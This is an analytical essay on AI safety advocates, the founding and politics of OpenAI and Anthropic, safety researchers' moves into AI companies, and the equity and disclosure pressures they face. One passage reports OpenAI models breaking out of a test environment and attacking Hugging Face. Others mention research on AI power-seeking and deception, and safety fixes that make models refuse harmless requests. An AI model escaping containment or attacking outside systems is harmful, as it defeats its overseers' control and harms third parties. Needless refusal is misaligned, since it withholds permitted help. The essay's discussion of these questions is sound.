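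The point about research is the strongest, though a government could in principle give outside researchers access to other companies' models. There is also some evidence for the influence. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable documents over the following months. But competition also worked against such precautions. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* observed in 2024 that Anthropic had repeatedly said it did not want to contribute to an arms race, and that many people by then thought it had the strongest public model. By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that his plan had failed. He still thought Anthropic was the most careful of the companies, but he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing what it did.

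The advocates seem to have influenced the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic more than most strategists influenced presidents. Carol Cohn wrote that strategic theory both "informs and legitimates" policy. In their emails, the founders were using the warnings to reach a decision, not to justify one they had already made for other reasons.

Legitimation is more likely when work continues after its original reason weakens, as the missile program did after the missile gap disappeared. OpenAI's founders wanted an open nonprofit that would prevent any one company from controlling AI. OpenAI later gave up most of its openness, and in 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, though a nonprofit kept control. It still says its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Its founders may have had good reasons for each change, but the stated purpose has stayed the same through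 so many of them that it no longer helps much in predicting what the company will do.

### Whether doom sells the product

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, published the best-known criticism of the whole project, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that the people who want to build AGI and many of those who fear it share a set of ideologies about transcending human limits, and that companies talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability for harms their products already cause.

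Other critics argue that when a company says its product might end the world, it is also advertising the product as extraordinarily powerful. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and adds a warning. Such criticism can give the company free advertising even when it comes from people with no stake in the company.

According to Interconnects, the belief that AI is unlike other technologies "goes beyond marketing", but it also helps companies tell "extremely compelling stories" about themselves, so it can be sincere and still good for business.

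The evidence that warning about AI's dangers is good for business is mixed. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse, and the announcement got far more coverage than most research does. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Either a cautious laboratory or one seeking publicity might have done this. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the shares ended their first day of trading at a value of about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan. The warning didn't put buyers off, but this doesn't show that it attracted them, and companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

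Advocates usually claim both that AI will soon do most people's jobs and that it may then kill them. Investors have obvious reasons to like the first claim, but the second adds little to the expected profits. A company can therefore repeat the first claim, and it benefits from the second only because that claim gets people's attention.

### Whether fear brings favorable rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one firm in it, gets regulation to serve its own interests. This can happen through fixed costs. If a law required $20 million of tests a year, a company earning $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its income on testing, and one earning $50 million would spend 40%.

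The investor Marc Andreessen had made a version of this argument in 2023 that fits outsiders better. He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because they could sell illegal liquor at high prices. In his view, sincere AI risk advocates are the Baptists, and executives who want protection from competitors are the bootleggers. His argument applies the legitimation claim to regulation, and it doesn't depend on his further belief that some of the Baptists were being paid.

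There is some evidence that outsiders' warnings helped to justify building AI. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates who favor binding rules on AI companies.

The companies' response to actual bills fits less well with the idea that regulation protects incumbents. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly every small developer. The bill might still have hurt people who build on models that large companies give away, and Interconnects listed limited access among the principles behind it. But if the bill protected incumbents, it should have been more popular with them. OpenAI opposed it, and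 Anthropic gave it only qualified support after lawmakers amended it.

Sacks could be right about Anthropic even if the industry as a whole doesn't want regulation. A company known for caution might gain from rules that it already follows and its rivals don't. However, a company that sincerely feared AI would support the same rules, so Anthropic's $40 million does little to show whether its motive is fear or self-interest. Support for a rule that would cost Anthropic more than it would cost its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

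### Racing a worse developer

The idea that a careful developer should build AI before a careless one does is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, and was roughly the Singularity Institute's original hope for itself. In Altman's email the careless developer was Google, while Musk worried about DeepMind, and several of Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI. Each new company also became another competitor for the others.

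Advocates had also warned about competition between AI developers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams that each wanted to build the first powerful AI and could go faster by skimping on safety. In their model, adding teams could make a disaster more likely. The founders of OpenAI accepted the advocates' description of the danger but started another lab, even though this result was an argument against doing so.

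A simpler calculation than theirs shows what the case for joining a race requires. Suppose that a reckless developer will cause a catastrophe with probability $r$ if it wins. A careful one would do so with a lower probability $s$, and it has a chance $q$ of winning if it enters. Its entry also makes the reckless developer hurry, which adds $d$ to that developer's risk. Entering reduces the total risk only if

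$$q\,s + (1-q)(r+d) < r, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad (1-q)\,d < q\,(r-s).$$

If $r$ is 20%, $s$ is 10% and $q$ is a quarter, then $d$ must be less than about 3.3 percentage points. Entry therefore increases the overall risk if competition pushes the reckless developer's risk above about 23%. The careful developer may also cut corners under pressure. If its own risk rises to 15%, the limit on $d$ falls to about 1.7 points.

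These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones. The founders of a new company would find it especially hard to estimate $s$, because it measures how careful they will turn out to be. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that everyone stops, which Altman had dismissed in one sentence.

The rival is now usually China. Dario Amodei argued in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should get powerful AI first and use its lead to secure their position. Haydn Belfield had warned his colleagues about being drawn into this kind of race. Risk arguments can justify a race, but governments also have other reasons to pursue one, and many of the people keenest on beating China don't think AI is especially dangerous. The Civitas Institute recounts that Vice President J. D. Vance dismissed safety concerns in a speech in Paris while the Trump administration was working to extend America's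 lead.

### Calls to stop and campaigns against the people who make them

People who were arguing to justify an industry would be unlikely to demand that it shut down. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They want an international ban on the work, with monitoring of even quite small clusters of advanced chips.

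In their view every developer would fail, so $s$ is as high as $r$, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and no company, however careful, can make the world safer by entering the race. OpenAI and Anthropic both began from the opposite belief, that it matters a great deal who builds AI first.

Other advocates have asked for less. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Anthropic told Semafor that its policy is not to sign petitions. This disappointed Tallinn, who had funded Anthropic and co-founded the institute. On the day Anthropic went public, more than a hundred protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". In 2026 some company leaders also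 called for a slower pace, while continuing to build.

These demands make it hard to believe that the advocates meant to help the companies, but they can't undo the help. Altman accepted the claim of writers like Yudkowsky and Bostrom that AI is dangerous but drew his own conclusion from it, and the writers had little control over that.

The industry's political spending is a second reason to doubt that warnings serve it. The super PAC Leading the Future, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It aimed to discourage AI regulation. One early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. He told Semafor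 that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman" (*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project, for information about their funding. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them.

The attacks increased in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that spread widely. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", and found that all nine increased sharply after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to Andreessen Horowitz, industry political groups or the White House. Johnston runs the Midas Project, so he was studying his own opponents, and he chose the accounts and categories.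 He acknowledged that some of the critics had no known industry ties and that the safety groups were also well funded.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which the Midas Project also published, has firmer evidence about payment. Philip Dowdell traced links in posts by more than 80 influencers to a marketing firm that pays for clicks, and found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, some of which promoted attacks on "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and Andreessen. The links are good evidence that somebody was paying, but they rarely identify the client. Many of the campaigns were about chip sales to China or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke", so safety advocates were only one of several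 targets.

Several attacks on the advocates were versions of the insider-legitimation critique. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First, a campaign aimed at conservatives, a front for effective altruists. The Dossier is Jordan Schachtel's newsletter, and Model Republic identifies him as an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group linked to Sacks. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, partly because it collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. It is reasonable to question METR's ties to RAND, but those ties don't show whether its tests are any good. There is no public evidence that the AI industry paid for the foundation's article.

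Warnings about AI could have helped OpenAI to attract money and staff in 2015, then become a nuisance to it once legislators started to act on them. The Air Force's attitude to RAND changed in a similar way. It threatened RAND's funding in the 1960s after years of using its reports to support budget requests. Brockman and Andreessen's spending of millions to oppose the people who give warnings suggests that the warnings aren't simply good for business, but it doesn't rule out that they helped to justify building AI.

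The industry is also divided, with one part now funding a campaign against safety advocates and another part helping them. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs by early November 2026, including $44.4 million by groups that wanted tighter rules. Much of that money came from Anthropic and its employees.

### Good AI, bad AI or no AI

Cohn complained that the experts around her compared good nuclear weapons with bad ones and never discussed having none. Gebru and Torres make nearly the same complaint about AI, saying that researchers are trying to build "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects to treating the industry's current path as "inevitable".

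The vocabulary of AI safety does tend to assume that AI will be built. "Alignment", the usual term for making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, only makes sense if there is a system to align. A safety researcher who reviews a model before its release can ask for a fix or a delay, but the company has normally already decided to train it. Altman went further in his email and treated the decision whether to build AI as one that humanity as a whole had no power to make.

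The comparison does not hold for the founders of the field. In Cohn's time, most calls to abolish nuclear weapons came from outside the profession. Among AI risk advocates, the most prominent call for a halt comes from Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to create the subject. A halt also differs from abolition because no country has a superintelligent system to give up. Ordinary voters have been willing to consider not building things. By Gage's count, they voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 2026, although mostly for reasons that had little to do with human extinction.

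The narrowing is easier to find in how commentators describe the debate. The Civitas Institute divides it into "accelerationists", who want AI companies to release powerful models quickly, and "doomers", who want extensive testing first. McGeorge Bundy's "wild men in the wings" at least rejected the war, whereas the extremists in this description would test a model before releasing it. The description omits anyone who would rather not build it.

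## How safety researchers moved into AI companies

By 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had teams of safety researchers, who worked to make AI systems behave as intended or to measure their dangers. Some of the best-known people from the early nonprofits and university institutes had joined them, and others had joined and later left.

### The first hires

DeepMind and OpenAI began building safety teams in 2016. Victoria Krakovna, one of the volunteers who started the Future of Life Institute, joined DeepMind that year. Jan Leike also joined DeepMind in 2016, after finishing a doctorate in Australia and spending a few months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Dario Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI the same year. Paul Christiano, a Berkeley computer scientist who had written a paper with MIRI's researchers, joined OpenAI in 2017, and Miles Brundage left the Oxford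 institute for OpenAI's policy team in 2018. Amodei was the only one of the five who came from industry.

In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei, DeepMind's Shane Legg and two colleagues published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments. A person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system is trained to do what that model predicts people will prefer, so people don't have to watch every attempt. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in code.

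The method partly addressed the advocates' old worry that programmers would specify a goal badly. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions, which helped create the company's most successful product. From then on, companies had both commercial and safety reasons to hire safety researchers.

### Anthropic, and the funders and theorists who followed

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and some said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also mattered. The founders were already company insiders, so the split brought in nobody from outside. Anthropic later hired outsiders, including Evan Hubinger, who came from MIRI in 2023.

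Researchers moved into, out of and between AI companies. Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021, but he started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI the same year. Allan Dafoe, who had founded the Oxford institute's program on AI governance, went to DeepMind.

Funders and theorists joined AI companies later. Holden Karnofsky had run Open Philanthropy, where he decided which outside safety groups to fund. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, and the company did not announce it, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. His job was to help write the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models.

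Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on whether AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them. He left at the end of October 2025 to help write the constitution for Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The constitution describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have.

The table follows six people whose moves are easy to date.

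| Person | Work outside AI companies | Work inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, from 2021; US AI Safety Institute, from 2024 | OpenAI, 2017–2021 |
| Jan Leike | Future of Humanity Institute, a few months in 2016 | DeepMind, from 2016; OpenAI, 2021–2024; Anthropic, from May 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy; Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, 2024 | OpenAI's board, 2017–2021; Anthropic, from January 2025 |
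| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, 2019–2025 | Anthropic, from November 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Research nonprofits before 2022; AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from 2024 | OpenAI, 2022–2024 |
| Steven Adler | Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, as co-founder | OpenAI, 2020–2024 |

Leike has worked almost entirely in companies, so it would be misleading to call him an outsider who went inside. Karnofsky and Carlsmith fit that description much better, since both had argued about AI risk for years before a company employed them. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Adler look more like defense intellectuals as Carol Cohn defined them, who moved in and out of government. We can't tell what is typical from six prominent people, though, because people who write essays about changing jobs are easy to trace and most safety researchers don't write one.

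### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but people familiar with the team later said it never received that much. The team lasted ten months, and Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike went to Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) said had benefited most from AI workers wanting an employer that took risks seriously.

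Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, estimated in August 2024 that the company had once had about thirty people working on AGI safety and that about sixteen remained. He told Fortune (2024) he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. His count was from memory, but he had worked with these people and the group was small enough to count.

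OpenAI has since closed or reorganized several more teams:

| Team | Task | Started | Ended | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of AI systems smarter than people | July 2023 | May 2024 | Both leaders left, and other teams took over the work |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | By 2024 | October 2024 | Brundage, its leader, left, and other members changed teams |
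| Mission alignment | Promotion of OpenAI's mission to benefit everyone | September 2024 | Early 2026 | All seven members changed teams |
| Preparedness | Assessment of catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | October 2023 | July 2026, by one disputed report | Senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects |

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the team's end and disclosed that its writer's boyfriend works at Anthropic. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and left the company that summer.

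The last case is harder to classify. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle these subjects. They disagree about whether that amounts to closing the team.

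Constantin thinks the important change was that no single team now sees the whole picture. That is a loss if a model's abilities are dangerous in combination but separate specialists each consider the ones they study tolerable. But specialists who sit beside the people building a model may learn of problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. The new arrangement could be better or worse for safety, but it makes it harder for an outsider to name the people responsible.

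In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left that summer.

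Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departing safety staff alongside the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who all left within about a month as the company prepared to go public. One anonymous source called the departures an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. The summer's exits are therefore poor evidence of a campaign against safety specifically. But a dispute about safety did lead OpenAI to fire three safety researchers in October, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

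### How many work inside and outside

Most safety researchers work outside the AI companies, according to the most detailed count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Of 604 technical researchers, it listed 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85, or about one in seven. The British government's AI Security Institute had 50.

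The person who compiled these figures looked at organizations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. For companies, the guess was based largely on published safety research, so it missed people who publish little or work on safety only part-time. A reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 members. The policy table leaves out Anthropic, even though the company employs policy staff. The figure for OpenAI, however, is very close to Kokotajlo's sixteen.

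The same post is less useful for history because it assumes that each organization always had as many researchers as it had when the post was written. This gives DeepMind 30 researchers in 2010, the year it started. The post's estimate for 2015 was about 50 in total, but a reader who was in the field then thought the true number was 30 at most. The author agreed that 50 was too high.

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count the people focused on safety at the leading AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a secondhand summary, gives the total as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts around 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and notes that Olson didn't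 say what counted as a safety job.

OpenAI can't have had both 15 safety researchers in 2025 and 200 in early 2026 under one definition, unless it hired at an astonishing rate. The larger figure probably includes people who test products for harmful answers or enforce rules against misuse. Both totals are defensible, but they give very different pictures of the migration. If Olson's 373 replaces the 85 in the earlier count, the companies' share of technical safety researchers becomes

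$$\frac{373}{604 - 85 + 373} = \frac{373}{892} \approx 42\%.$$

That figure certainly overstates the companies' share, because it uses a broad definition for people inside them and a narrow one for people outside. The true share is probably between 14% and 42%. By either count, most of the field has not moved into frontier companies.

MATS, the largest training program for newcomers to AI safety, takes about 120 fellows at a time and pairs them with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from nonprofits, the British institute and RAND. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded an organization. The 80% includes alumni at companies, nonprofits, universities and governments, so it doesn't show how many work at companies.

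A more detailed survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew responses from 123 alumni. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the respondents were self-selected and heavily skewed toward the engaged and successful. Someone who tried for a safety job, failed and went back to ordinary programming had little reason to fill it in. It is also unclear which way this would bias the balance between companies and outside groups, because company staff may have been eager to report a prestigious job or too busy to answer.

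### Why they moved

Access is the easiest reason to defend, since a researcher who wants to examine or retrain a company's best model usually has to work there. Companies can also spend far more on computing. MATS offers each fellow $12,000 for it, while a frontier model can cost well over $100 million to train. Outsiders can do a great deal with models that anyone can download, but those are often weaker than the ones that worry people most.

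Some safety work hardly exists outside AI companies. A fix that stops a model from giving dangerous answers may also make it refuse harmless requests or write worse code, and a company has to balance these effects in a product people are using. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a 2026 post on an effective altruism forum, distinguishes this balancing from research on new methods and says that no one can study it outside a frontier company. That seems right about the balancing, but it is a reason for some safety researchers to work in companies, not for most of them to.

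Money presumably mattered as well, although few people give it as a reason. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, a junior researcher at Oxford earned around £40,000 a year. AI companies advertise research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars plus equity. An idealist might take such a job without caring much about the salary, so we can't infer anyone's motive from the pay gap. But the gap makes it harder for a nonprofit to keep a researcher with a family and a mortgage.

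Carlsmith gives the fullest account of the argument that safety researchers can gain influence by joining an AI company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that after years of writing about AI development from a distance, he wanted to be in direct contact with it and to work with the people most likely to put any solution into practice. He concedes that his new job, working on a constitution for an AI system, may not address the main danger. A constitution can forbid the system to seize power, but the harder problem may be building a system that obeys it. He still thinks that the document could matter in ways nobody has foreseen, and that he is unusually well suited to working on it.

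He then considers the objection that a company like Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race. He thinks it does more good, mainly because a frontier company can do things that others can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger or sharing evidence of it. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels "worse in the no-Anthropic case", but he is less sure of this than he would like. He adds that he might reasonably work there even if the company were harmful overall, if his own work made things better.

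This last argument is sound for one person but less so for many. Each researcher may be right that the company job is more useful than the alternative. But if most of the people able to criticize Anthropic's safety work join the company, everyone else loses their scrutiny, even though no single decision to join causes that loss. Carlsmith, who calls his own choice "biting the bullet", raises this worry himself, mentioning groupthink and people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic.

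The loss of research jobs outside AI companies was a smaller reason for the move than the others. By the Future of Humanity Institute's own account, in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. Its two best-known philosophers did not join AI companies. Nick Bostrom set up a small research organization, and Toby Ord stayed at Oxford. The hiring freeze may have sent more researchers to companies than the closing did, since a young researcher who would have applied to Oxford in 2021 could apply to Anthropic instead.

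*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three technical groups that had closed, all in 2024: the Oxford institute, MIRI's research program and Sam Bowman's group at New York University. Together they had about 25 researchers. Bowman had gone to Anthropic, so his move may have caused his group's closing rather than resulted from it. Meanwhile, the number of technical safety organizations had been growing by about 24% a year. Jobs outside the companies were becoming more plentiful, though this did little to help researchers who wanted permanent university posts.

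### Who stayed out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stayed at MIRI, which turned from research to campaigning for a halt to AI development, and Stuart Russell stayed at Berkeley. AI companies are awkward places to work for people who want governments to stop or slow AI development, because the companies have strong reasons to resist such limits. Carlsmith accepts that the limits are extremely important but denies that outsiders are always better placed to secure them, since companies can also support regulation and publish evidence of danger.

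The researchers who join companies therefore differ from those who don't, and this difference alone could produce agreement inside the companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 safety researchers split evenly over whether a careful company makes the world safer. If 40% of the believers and 5% of the doubters take company jobs, the companies get 120 believers and 15 doubters. About 89% of their safety staff would then think that careful companies help, compared with 50% of the whole field.

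### The pace compared with RAND's

Cold War defense intellectuals and AI risk advocates both spent about fifteen years outside the institutions they studied before those institutions hired many of them. RAND began work in 1946, and its analysts entered the Pentagon in large numbers in 1961. The Singularity Institute started in 2000, and DeepMind and OpenAI began building safety teams in 2016.

Robert McNamara hired RAND's analysts within months of taking office and gave them real authority. Safety researchers entered AI companies more slowly, over a decade, and mostly in research jobs. Many could advise against releasing a model but could not stop its release. Anthropic is the exception, because people worried about AI founded it and run it. RAND's closest equivalent came in 1973, when James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst, became Secretary of Defense.

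The strategists' government jobs also tended to end with the administration that had hired them. Charles Hitch, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven had all left the Pentagon by early 1969, when Richard Nixon became president. Elections regularly sent defense intellectuals back to universities and think tanks, where they could criticize their successors. AI companies have no comparable turnover, so safety researchers usually leave only if they resign or lose their jobs.

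## How employment changes incentives and thinking

Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky argued about AI risk for years before Anthropic hired them, so a salary there can't explain their early beliefs. But a job can change which beliefs people act on, what they say in public and which new opinions they form. The evidence is better for the effects of money and contracts, which leave documents behind, than for the effect of colleagues.

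### Shares that staff earn by staying

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. Some of it comes as options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, and some as restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee meets certain conditions, usually working at the company for a set time. This process is called vesting. Under a common four-year schedule, someone with a grant of 40,000 shares gets 10,000 after a year and the rest gradually over the next three. A person who leaves after eighteen months keeps 15,000 and gives up 25,000.

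Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 gave these awards a public market price. Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. At that price, the average award among roughly 5,300 employees was worth about $43.9 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That figure is before taxes and the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. The amounts also varied widely between employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, counted at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) put the number at about 600.

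The stock units matter most for independence because, on the first day of trading, employees still had to stay at the company to receive them. At the offer price, the units were worth about $85 billion, an average of about $16 million per employee.

The average employee holds options and stock units covering about 530,000 shares, so each dollar off the share price costs that employee about $530,000 on paper. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, a paper loss of about $4.7 million for the average employee. Defense intellectuals had no comparable stake. RAND paid its analysts well but, as a nonprofit, had no shares to give them. On money alone, the dependence claim fits a safety researcher at Anthropic better than it fitted Albert Wohlstetter.

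Staff can't sell all their shares at once, because a lock-up agreement releases the shares in stages. They could sell 10% on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The table gives the first stages from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The first row covers current and former staff, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders. The later rows also include business partners' shares.

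| Date | Shares newly free for sale, at most |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Just after the company reports its 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares become available to sell over the following year. Staff who plan to sell therefore have a reason to care about the share price over the next few weeks, when a worrying disclosure would be especially expensive.

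The company doesn't always follow this incentive. On December 2, less than two weeks before the second release, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow parts of its next model's development for safety reasons, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026). Investors might reward a reputation for caution, but a company focused on next month's share price would probably have delayed the announcement.

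Most employees can't affect the share price on their own, so equity gives them little reason to fudge a particular test. But it does give them a reason to avoid being fired and to feel relieved when a colleague concludes that a model is safe to release. The conflict of interest is stronger for the few people whose judgment could delay a launch.

Money can also make people more independent once they have it. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich employees would leave. Someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign over a principle, while a recent hire whose shares haven't vested would lose a lot of money by resigning.

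### What people who leave may say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which most people would regard as pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

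Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents that had his signature and contained similar terms. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

A threat can work even if no one carries it out. The secrecy also hurt people outside OpenAI, who couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because a contract required it. The lack of complaints from former staff before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they thought OpenAI was behaving well.

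Anthropic's record was better, but one of its founders acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He said Anthropic had never tied these promises to vested equity, was removing them from its standard agreements, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

Legal protection has improved since then, but it is narrow. Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI system is often legal. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe even if the company has broken no law. It also requires the largest developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company.

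The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies to what they tell the authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not to what they tell newspapers. A safety researcher who thinks a model could help someone kill hundreds of people can report this through a protected channel, but these provisions don't protect an engineer in another department who thinks the company is wrong to race.

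### Review of publications, and access to secrets

Before publishing his essay about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith showed it to the communications staff of both his old and new employers. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself. In the essay, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits and said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. Review evidently doesn't rule out severe criticism, but Carlsmith was a well-known writer who had not yet started the job, and outsiders can't know how many essays employees decided not to write.

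When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that the constraints on what he could publish had become too much for him, although he thought some constraints were reasonable and he had helped write the company's rules. He also said he wanted to be less biased, because it is hard to be impartial about an organization when you work with its people every day.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look worse or less safe than rivals, and another about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

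Companies have good reasons to review papers, which could reveal trade secrets or help someone build a weapon. But even honest papers can mislead readers if reviewers approve some results more readily than others. Suppose a company's researchers complete twenty studies, and ten of them find a serious problem. If reviewers approve all the reassuring studies and half of the worrying ones, only a third of the published studies will report a serious problem, even though half of all the studies found one.

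Staff also lose access when they leave. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, writes that frontier companies closely guard information such as which earlier models a new one builds on and how fast their training results are improving. A researcher who resigns from Anthropic can no longer follow that progress or examine its unreleased models. Losing this access may matter more than losing the salary to someone who joined to study the most capable systems.

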